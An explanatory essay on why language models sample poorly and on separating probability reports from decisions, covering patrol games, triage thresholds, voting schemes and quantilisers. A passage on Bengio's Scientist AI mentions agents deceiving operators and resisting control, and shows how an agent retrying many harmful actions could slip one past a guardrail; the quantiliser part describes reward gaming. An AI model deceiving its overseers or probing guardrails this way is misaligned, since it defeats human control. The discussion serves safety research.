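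In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) gave this patrol task to three Gemini models. The prompt told the model to choose each server with equal probability so that an attacker who adapted to its behaviour couldn't exploit it. They ran the prompt 1,024 times in separate conversations. An attacker who knows how often the agent inspects each server does best by attacking the one it inspects least. If the agent inspects that server with probability m, the attack succeeds with probability 1 − m. With four servers, m is at most 25%, so the attack succeeds with a probability of at least 75%.

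| Patrol agent | Success rate of the best attack |
|---|---|
| Uniform choice | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 99.9% |

Two of the models left one server almost completely unguarded. Their choices varied too little, whereas the choices of the models in Goldstein's argument vary too much.

The models generally interpreted the researchers' request correctly. When asked to pick a random digit from 0 to 9, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly wrote in its reasoning that each digit should have a one in ten chance, then picked 7. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that its internal random number generator had produced a 3, but answered 8. The order of the options also influenced the choice. A model that favoured "up" in one list of five game controls favoured "left" and "right" when the researchers rearranged the list.

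To see whether training contributes to the bias, Gu and colleagues asked for a random digit without any written reasoning and read the probabilities of the first token. They compared two post-trained models with the base models, which had only been pretrained.

| Model | Probability of its favourite digit |
|---|---|
| Uniform choice | 10% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 13.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.2% |
| OLMo3-7B-Base | 13.6% |
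| OLMo3-7B-Think | 69.4% |

The base models were much closer to uniform, so post-training probably makes the bias much worse. Reward training tends to concentrate probability on a few answers, which fits this result, but the comparison doesn't show which stage of post-training was responsible.

Raising the temperature didn't solve the problem. Gu and colleagues tried settings from 0 to 2, and the results failed statistical tests every time. Higher temperatures brought the frequencies somewhat closer to the target, but above 2 the models often didn't answer in the required format. Turning off written reasoning didn't help either. Without it, Qwen3-8B chose 42 every time the researchers asked for a number from 1 to 100.

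When the target distribution was uniform, showing a model all its previous choices led it to pick each option roughly equally often overall, but it then tended to avoid repeating its latest choice. If an agent patrolling servers had this habit, an attacker could exploit it by striking the server the agent had just inspected.

The models did much better when Gu and colleagues supplied a random number between 0 and 1 in the prompt. To pick one of seven colours, for example, Qwen3-32B divided the interval into seven equal parts and found the part that contained the number. With this method, Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters passed a statistical test for random digits, and those with at least 8 billion also passed for numbers from a bell curve. These models could sample from the distribution they were asked for, but only when the randomness came from outside.

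Letting the model write and run code helped only if each run started differently. Programs generate "random" numbers by applying a fixed formula to a starting value called a seed, so the same seed always gives the same numbers. The models usually wrote code without setting a seed, and the environment that ran the code apparently started from the same state each time. Telling the models to use the current time as the seed worked well for Gemini 3 Pro, but Gemini 2.5 models sometimes did not follow the instruction. Runs that started at almost the same moment could still give similar results. Gu and colleagues suggest giving models a random number generator that keeps its state between calls.

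Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, found a remedy that needs no tool. They prompt the model to write a random string of characters and then use it to choose. One method that models came up with is to add the characters' numerical codes, divide the sum by the number of options and use the remainder. For example, the characters k, 7 and Q have the codes 107, 55 and 81, which add up to 243. Dividing by 4 leaves a remainder of 3, so a patrol agent that numbers its servers from 0 to 3 would inspect server 3.

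This works because the biases of individual characters largely cancel out. Suppose each character has an 80% chance of having an odd code, independently of the others. The sum of n codes is then odd with probability (1 − (−0.6)ⁿ)/2, which is 80% for one character and 49.7% for ten. Misaki and Akiba also prove a similar result for characters that depend on earlier ones, using a different way of converting the string into a choice. The string still has to vary, since a model that always wrote the same one would always make the same choice.

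They measured the distance between the requested and actual frequencies with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. The table shows the divergence multiplied by 1,000.

| Model | Two unequal options: plain request | With random string | Nine unequal options: plain request | With random string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 117 | 10 | 290 | 34 |
| o4-mini (high reasoning) | 86 | 13 | 62 | 19 |
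| DeepSeek-V3 | 111 | 4 | 297 | 45 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70 | 2 | 138 | 18 |
| QwQ-32B | 110 | 2 | 261 | 11 |

GPT-4o's score of 117 for two options was the same in every repetition. It is exactly the score a model would get by always giving the likelier answer when asked for a 70/30 split. That would be the best strategy for guessing cards, but here the instruction was to match the probabilities. With the string method, models could also play a mixed strategy in rock-paper-scissors against programs that look for patterns in an opponent's moves.

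A model that can follow stated probabilities may still not know which probabilities to use. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested both abilities in six models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, in a game where one player, Row, chooses Top or Bottom while the other, Column, chooses Left or Right. The table shows Row's prize and then Column's, as multiples of a base prize.

| | Left | Right |
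|---|---|---|
| Top | k, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

At equilibrium, each player's probabilities must make the other player indifferent. Column's prizes are symmetrical, so Row must play Top half the time whatever k is. If Column plays Left with probability q, Row is indifferent when kq + (1 − q) = q + 2(1 − q), which gives q = 1/k. Raising Row's prize for Top should therefore change Column's behaviour but not Row's.

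The models did nearly the reverse. With written reasoning and k = 8, all six played Top in at least 95% of Row's games; people in an earlier experiment did so 96% of the time. As Column, most of the models played Left less often when k rose from 2 to 4, but hardly changed when it rose to 8. At k = 2, the average for Row was close to the correct 50%, but only because Foster had varied the order of the options. Gemma 4 picked the first option listed in all 1,440 of its replies.

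If Row plays Top 97% of the time at k = 8, a Column player who knows this can always play Right. Row then wins an average of 1.03 base prizes, compared with 1.875 at equilibrium. But Foster's prompt described a single game against an unknown participant. Top is the better choice for Row if Column plays Left more than one time in eight, and Luna played Left 23% of the time. Favouring Top may therefore be a reasonable bet in a single game. It becomes a serious weakness only when opponents can learn the habit, for example by playing many copies of the same model.

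In a separate task, Foster told the models exactly how likely each choice should be. Without a tool, none of them reliably followed the stated probabilities, even when shown their earlier choices. *Failure to Mix* (2025) had found the same problem in a matching-pennies game, where models worked out the correct mixed strategy in their reasoning but failed to carry it out. With a random number generator, Foster's models followed stated probabilities much more closely. But most of them remained exploitable in the game even with the generator, because they still had to choose the probabilities themselves.

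## How can reporting and acting be separated in a working system?

A developer can use a random number generator so that the language model doesn't have to draw at random. The developer can also move the choice of action out of the model, so that the model only reports how likely things are and ordinary software decides what to do. The idea that beliefs and decisions need separate treatment is older than language models. Philippe Smets, who studied mathematical models of uncertainty, proposed an unusually strict version of it.

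### Smets's two levels

Smets (2000), in *Belief Functions and the Transferable Belief Model*, distinguishes a credal level, where an agent holds beliefs, from a pignistic level, where it uses them to make decisions. The agent needs ordinary probabilities at the pignistic level to calculate expected utilities, but its beliefs at the credal level can commit to less than a full probability distribution.

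In one of his examples, a witness whom a detective considers 70% reliable testifies that a killer is a man. The detective has no other reason to suspect a man or a woman. Smets assigns 0.7 of the detective's belief to "man" and none to "woman". The other 0.3 stays uncommitted, because an unreliable witness gives no information either way. If the detective has to bet, the uncommitted part is split equally between the two possibilities, which gives "man" a betting probability of 0.7 + 0.15 = 0.85. In general, the betting probability of a possibility x is

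Σ m(A)/|A|,

where the sum runs over every set A that contains x, m(A) is the belief committed to A and to nothing more specific, and |A| is the number of possibilities in A.

An ordinary Bayesian calculation also gives 0.85, so both theories lead to the same bet. But Smets's version shows that 0.15 of the 0.85 comes from an even split rather than from the testimony, which helps someone decide whether to look for another witness.

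The weakness of even splits is that they depend on how the agent lists the possibilities. Smets describes a power-plant guard who knows nothing about two circuits, one with two possible states and one with three. The guard's betting probability is 1/2 for state C1 of the first circuit and 1/3 for state D1 of the second. The guard then learns from the manual that C1 and D1 always occur together. Smets keeps both numbers, since they belong to different lists of options, or "betting frames". A guard who bet at both prices could pay $50 for a bet that returns $100 if C1 occurs, sell the same bet on D1 for $33, and lose $17 whatever happened. As *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) explains, Smets wanted probabilities at the decision level to avoid sure losses, and he required the agent to choose a betting frame first. That prevents this loss, but the probability then depends on a choice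 that the evidence doesn't settle.

The language model systems below use probabilities for both reporting and deciding, so they don't need Smets's formula. But as in his approach, a fixed rule turns beliefs into a decision.

### One decision, step by step

Suppose an agent looks after a company's server and an update becomes available. The agent can install it now, back up the data before installing it, or postpone it. A separated system would decide in four steps:

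1. A program asks the language model how likely the update is to be faulty. The prompt contains the evidence but no actions or payoffs. The program asks five times, gets 3%, 5%, 5%, 4% and 8%, and averages them to 5%.
2. The company states how good or bad each result would be, without seeing the forecast.
3. The program calculates the expected utility of each action.
4. The program takes the action with the highest expected utility.

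| Action | Utility if the update is sound (95%) | Utility if it is faulty (5%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install now | 10 | −500 | −15.5 |
| Back up, then install | 7 | −20 | 5.65 |
| Postpone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Backing up first has the highest expected utility, even though installing now is better if the update is sound and postponing is better if it is faulty. An agent that sampled an outcome from its forecast and acted as if it were true would therefore never back up. It would install immediately 95% of the time, for an expected utility of −14.7. Acting on the most likely outcome would be slightly worse, at −15.5.

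The calculation also shows how accurate the forecast needs to be. Backing up is best for any fault probability between about 0.6% and 26%, so all five of the model's answers lead to the same action. If the company changes its utilities, the program can repeat the last two steps without querying the model again. If the agent will face many similar decisions and can learn from each, posterior sampling may be a better rule for the last step.

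Keeping payoffs out of the first prompt matters because they can change the forecast. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tested six small models on 200 cases from fields such as finance, medicine and education. When the prompt asked for an immediate answer, adding payoffs without changing the evidence shifted the reported probabilities by roughly 16 to 24 percentage points more than sampling noise would explain.

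### Tests against asking directly

Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested an early system of this kind, *DeLLMa*, on choosing which fruit to plant and which share to buy. A language model lists unknown factors that could affect the result, such as the weather, and rates the possible values of each from "very likely" to "very unlikely". A program converts these ratings into probabilities and samples possible futures. The model then ranks combinations of an action and a future, such as planting pears in a dry year. A statistical method turns the rankings into utilities, and the program averages these for each action and picks the action with the highest average.

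| Share of best choices found | Fruit | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| DeLLMa | 73.3% | 64.2% |
| o1-preview, asked directly | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Choosing at random | about 30% | about 30% |

Asking directly was hardly better than guessing, even with o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The tests are narrow, though, because the 120 fruit problems are all the possible menus of two or more fruits from the same seven, judged by one year's prices and yields. The share problems also use only seven shares and a single month. A system that answered correctly only when the best fruit was on the menu would score 52.5%. If it also picked the second-best fruit whenever the best was missing, it would score 78%.

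The forecasts also contributed less than the design suggests. In a smaller version of the fruit test, GPT-4 scored 60.0% with its own forecasts and 58.3% when Liu and colleagues made every possible value equally likely. The ranking step probably did much of the forecasting, since ranking pears in a dry year against avocados in a wet one requires estimating prices and yields. DeLLMa therefore shows that working through possible futures helps, but it is weaker evidence that separating beliefs from utilities does.

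Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues separated reporting from acting more cleanly. Each case involved a yes-or-no event and two possible errors, so the best action depended only on whether the reported probability was above a threshold set by the severity of each error. When the small models answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they reported in the same reply. A one-line program could apply the threshold correctly every time, but only if it had the severity of each error as a number.

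Getting those numbers from a written description is harder. The researchers described the same costs in eight ways, including as insurance, a bet and a guaranteed payment. Training models to keep their original forecast and choose the action it implied reduced errors, and the improvement carried over to new subject areas. But models trained to answer directly still chose wrongly 16% to 43% of the time when a whole class of descriptions had been left out of training and they were tested on that class.

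Sometimes the description leaves out one or both costs. In a further test, half the prompts replaced one or both with an irrelevant detail, such as how long the paperwork would take. For these prompts, the right response was to report a probability, name the missing cost and make no decision. In the best system, one trained model checked whether any cost was missing, and another made the decision if none was.

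| System | Correctly identified which costs were missing, if any | Got the whole task right |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, asked directly | 11–43% | 30% at most |
| One trained model for both jobs | 85–99.7% | 78–94% |
| Two trained models | 85–99.7% | 88–99% for five of the six models |

For the sixth model, the smallest Gemma, dividing the work scored within two points of using one model. These scores measure whether decisions fit the model's own forecasts, so a system could score well even if its forecasts were wrong.

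An earlier evaluation of emergency triage found that ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, sent only 48% of emergency cases to hospital and wrongly referred about 10% of the others. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) asked several models for the probability of an emergency in the same cases. All ranked the patients well, including GPT-5-mini, which the service reportedly used. When the prompt said that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as a needless referral, GPT-5-mini caught roughly 50% more emergencies without making more needless referrals. Much of the original failure therefore seems to have come from how the service weighed the two errors.

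Prompts gave uneven control over that weighing, however. Claude Fable 5 moved in the requested direction but not far enough at the extremes, and GPT-5-mini barely responded with its reasoning set to minimal. A hospital can instead use past cases to choose a threshold and apply it in software. If a missed emergency is five times as bad as a needless referral, the hospital should refer patients whose true risk is above 1/6. If only one in six past patients to whom the model gave a 40% risk turned out to be emergencies, the hospital sets the threshold at 40%, which corrects for the model's exaggeration without retraining it. This works as long as the model still ranks patients correctly and exaggerates by the same amount as it did in the past cases.

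The main analysis included only 64 emergencies, which probably represent four medical situations because each written case appeared in 16 versions. A broader analysis of 640 urgent cases found a smaller improvement. GPT-5-mini caught roughly 30% more of them and made slightly more needless referrals.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models deciding whether to accept contracts acted approximately as expected-utility maximisers, given their own estimates of success. For such a model, an outside calculation would usually lead to the same choice, but it would still let the user set the utilities and see why the system chose as it did.

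### Turning many samples into one choice

The server program averaged five numbers, but a system that samples whole answers needs another way to combine them. Majority voting, also called self-consistency, returns the most common final answer and ignores differences in the reasoning. Minimum Bayes risk decoding returns the candidate y with the lowest average loss against all the samples:

R(y) = (1/n) Σ L(y, yᵢ).

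Here y₁ to yₙ are the samples and L is the loss from answering y when yᵢ is right. If L is 0 for a match and 1 for anything else, R(y) is the share of samples that disagree with y, so the answer with the most votes has the lowest risk. *It's MBR All the Way Down* (2023) treats majority voting as a special case for this reason. With any other loss, the lowest-risk answer can differ from the one with the most votes.

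Suppose an agent must reserve computer time for a job, and seven sampled estimates of the job's length are 10, 10, 10, 30, 31, 32 and 33 minutes. The last column assumes a penalty of 10 for each missing minute and 1 for each spare minute.

| Reservation | Votes | Average error in minutes | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3 | 12.3 | 122.9 |
| 30 minutes | 1 | 9.4 | 17.1 |
| 31 minutes | 1 | 9.6 | 13.4 |
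| 32 minutes | 1 | 10.0 | 11.3 |
| 33 minutes | 1 | 10.7 | 10.7 |

Voting treats 30 and 31 as different answers, so it picks 10 minutes even though four of the seven samples are 30 minutes or more. Minimum Bayes risk decoding picks 30 minutes if the loss is the size of the error, and 33 if running out of time is ten times as bad as having time to spare. This is the same calculation as in the server example, with the samples as the forecast and the loss function supplying the utilities.

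The best answer need not be one of the samples. If the loss is the square of the error, the best reservation is the average of all seven, 22.3 minutes. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) applies this idea by converting answers into a structure, such as a number, for which a program can calculate the best response directly. The calculated responses did better than the best of the sampled ones.

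Other methods also vote, but use more information about each sample. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024) describes weighted voting, in which a reward model scores each sample and the program adds up the scores for each answer. If the three 10-minute samples scored 0.2 each and the 30-minute sample scored 0.9, 30 minutes would win by 0.9 to 0.6. *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models* (2025) has the model rank several answers in each sample, so that second choices count too. Suppose that out of 100 samples, 40 rank A first, 35 rank B first, and 25 rank C first and B second. A simple vote picks A, but eliminating the last-placed C and transferring its votes to B gives B a 60 to 40 win.

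All these methods depend on samples from the model. If reward training has made a model overconfident, nearly every sample may contain the same mistake, and changing the loss function will not reveal it.

### A predictor with no goals of its own

In the server example, the language model that makes the forecast might also be able to pursue goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose building a predictor without goals. They worry that very capable agents, whether trained to imitate people or to maximise reward, could deceive their operators and resist control. Their alternative, Scientist AI, would have one part that generates theories to explain the available data and another that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities.

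One intended use of the predictor is as a guardrail. Before an agent acts, the predictor estimates the probability that the proposed action will cause harm, and a separate rule blocks the action if that probability is above a limit set by the operator. Suppose the agent proposes deleting some old files and the limit is 0.1%. If the predictor estimates a 0.2% chance of serious data loss, the rule blocks the deletion. The operator makes the value judgement when setting the limit, so the predictor doesn't need to make one.

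A prediction can still affect the world. For example, forecasting that a candidate will lose an election may discourage their supporters from voting. A system rewarded for accurate forecasts might then learn to favor self-fulfilling ones. Bengio and colleagues propose asking what would happen if the predictor didn't exist or had no effect on the world. This removes the incentive, but the resulting forecast may be wrong about the real world, where people do read it.

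A powerful predictor might also develop hidden goals. Bengio and colleagues reply that their training objective has a single best solution, the correct probabilities, and that more computing power should bring the system closer to it. The log score has the same property. But a system that is close to the best solution on average can still be badly wrong on a few questions, which could be the ones about harm.

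A short program could also easily turn the predictor back into an agent. It would query the predictor for the probability of reaching a goal after each possible action, then take the action with the highest probability. The four-step server system does nearly this. The safety of the whole system therefore depends on the predictor, who controls that program, and what the program is allowed to do.

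A guardrail can also fail if the agent it checks can keep trying. Suppose it wrongly approves one harmful action in 1,000, and its errors are independent. If an agent submits 1,000 different harmful actions, there is a 63% chance that the guardrail will approve at least one. Limiting the number of attempts and treating repeated refusals as a warning would both help. Bengio and colleagues present a research plan, so these objections can't yet be tested on a working system.

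### When the utilities are wrong

Searching for the best action causes a similar problem when the utilities contain errors. Suppose 100 actions are equally good, but the agent's estimates of their value have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 2.5 too high on average, because choosing the highest estimate favours actions with large positive errors. This doesn't matter if the actions really are equally good, but it can be disastrous if the estimates leave out a serious harm. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of a system that maximises its stock-market winnings without regard for whether it causes a crash.

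The announcement describes Jessica Taylor's alternative, the quantiliser. A quantiliser needs a trusted distribution D over actions, such as the probability that a competent person would take each one. The agent ranks the actions by estimated utility, keeps the highest-ranked ones that together make up a fraction q of D's probability, and samples from those in proportion to their probability under D. With q = 0.1, it picks at random from the best 10% of what the person might do.

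Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves the property that limits the damage. An action entirely within the top fraction has its probability divided by q, which makes it 1/q times as likely as before. An action below the cut-off gets probability zero, and one that straddles the cut-off gets something in between. So for every action a, the quantiliser's probability satisfies

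Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be the action's hidden cost, which is never negative and which the utility estimate leaves out. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a) c(a).

The expected hidden cost is therefore at most 1/q times what it would be under the trusted distribution, or ten times when q = 0.1. The bound holds even if nobody knows which actions have hidden costs.

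Suppose a person would choose each of 1,000 trading strategies equally often, and the strategies' estimated profits are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The strategy with the highest estimate also causes a crash that costs 1,000, but its estimate doesn't include that cost.

| Rule | Average estimated profit | Expected hidden cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the person (q = 1) | 50 | 1 | 49 |
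| Quantilise with q = 0.1 | 95 | 10 | 85 |
| Quantilise with q = 0.01 | 99.5 | 100 | −0.5 |
| Always take the highest estimate | 100 | 1,000 | −900 |

Going from the top 10% to the top 1% adds only 4.5 to the profit but multiplies the hidden cost by ten. The agent must choose at random, because one that always took the best action in the top 10% would choose the crash every time. The proof that always taking a best action maximises expected utility applies to the true utilities, which this agent doesn't have.

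The guarantee depends on the trusted distribution rarely including harmful actions. Carey reasons that a good teacher may forget to mention a danger, but shouldn't often do the dangerous thing while demonstrating the task. If the person in the example caused a crash on one day in ten, the bound for q = 0.1 would allow the agent to cause one every day. Carey also shows that quantilising gives the best guarantee when the estimate of an action's value may be far too high. If the estimate may be far too low but not far too high, either imitation or full maximisation gives a better guarantee.

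Long tasks weaken the bound. If an agent quantilises separately at each of ten steps with q = 0.5, a particular sequence of actions can become up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely as under the trusted distribution. Quantilising over whole plans would limit the factor to 2, but would require a trusted distribution over plans.

Carey tested the method on three simulated tasks in which the reward omitted part of the real goal. In one, a pinball game, the agent could score highly by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer didn't want. On all three tasks, quantilisers achieved more of the real goal than agents trained to maximise the stated reward. They did substantially better than imitation of the human players on one task, at q = 0.01, and somewhat worse on the other two. Most of the benefit seems to have come from staying close to human behaviour.

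According to a commenter in Forethought's newsletter, how to train a quantiliser is an open problem. Developers can get a similar guarantee without training by sampling n actions from a trusted model and taking the one with the highest estimated utility. The agent can take an action only if it is among the n samples, and the chance of that is at most n times its probability under the trusted model. Choosing the best of ten samples therefore raises the expected hidden harm by a factor of ten at most. For a language model, it is hard to find a distribution that deserves this trust, because pretraining text includes examples of reckless behaviour and reward training changes the model's behaviour in ways that are hard to trace.

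### What separation costs

A system that acts only on a model's reported probabilities can lose information. Yamin and colleagues found in the medical tests that a model's decisions sometimes reflect evidence that its reports leave out. A developer could recover some of this information by also asking the model for a recommendation and using past cases to estimate how much weight to give it. The final decision would still come from the calculation outside the model.

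People may also disagree about the utilities, or be unable to state them. A crowded city hospital and a remote clinic could reasonably want different thresholds for the same patient. When Liu and colleagues compared pairs of actions and outcomes, they agreed with one another 77.5% of the time, and GPT-4's rankings agreed with theirs 70.4% of the time. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues recommend that a system with no stated priorities should ask for them or use a cautious default that it states openly. If the choice is left to the model, it weighs the errors in a way that nobody has chosen.

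The calculation also needs a list of actions and outcomes. If nobody had thought of backing up the server, the program would have postponed the update. A model choosing freely might have suggested the backup, so it can make sense to have the model propose actions as well as forecast their results.

Finally, separate steps take more time and money. DeLLMa cost between $0.09 and $0.37 per decision, similar to the $0.21 for o1-preview, but an agent that used DeLLMa for each of 200 steps could spend up to $74 on decisions alone. If a separate calculation costs an additional $0.30 and lowers the chance of a wrong decision from 5% to 2%, it pays for itself only when a wrong decision costs more than $10. It could be worth running before an agent deletes a customer's data, but not when the agent is choosing which file to open next.

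### Tasks that need only one distribution

When the task is to imitate something that varies, the agent should choose its actions with the same probabilities it forecasts. If 60% of the public support a proposal, a model simulating 1,000 survey respondents should have about 600 support it. Choosing the most likely answer each time would produce 1,000 supporters. The same applies to simulated drivers in a traffic model, fictional users who test a website, and game characters meant to behave like ordinary people. The system may still need an external source of random numbers to get the proportions right.

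A decision based on such a simulation should not be sampled, even though the simulated behavior should be. Suppose 60% of a shop's visitors would buy a product at $8 and 45% would buy it at $12. Sampled customers would bring in about $4.80 per visitor at the lower price and $5.40 at the higher one, so a shop that wants the most revenue should charge $12 every time. If each simulated customer instead did whatever was most likely, everyone would buy at $8 and nobody at $12, and the shop would wrongly choose $8.
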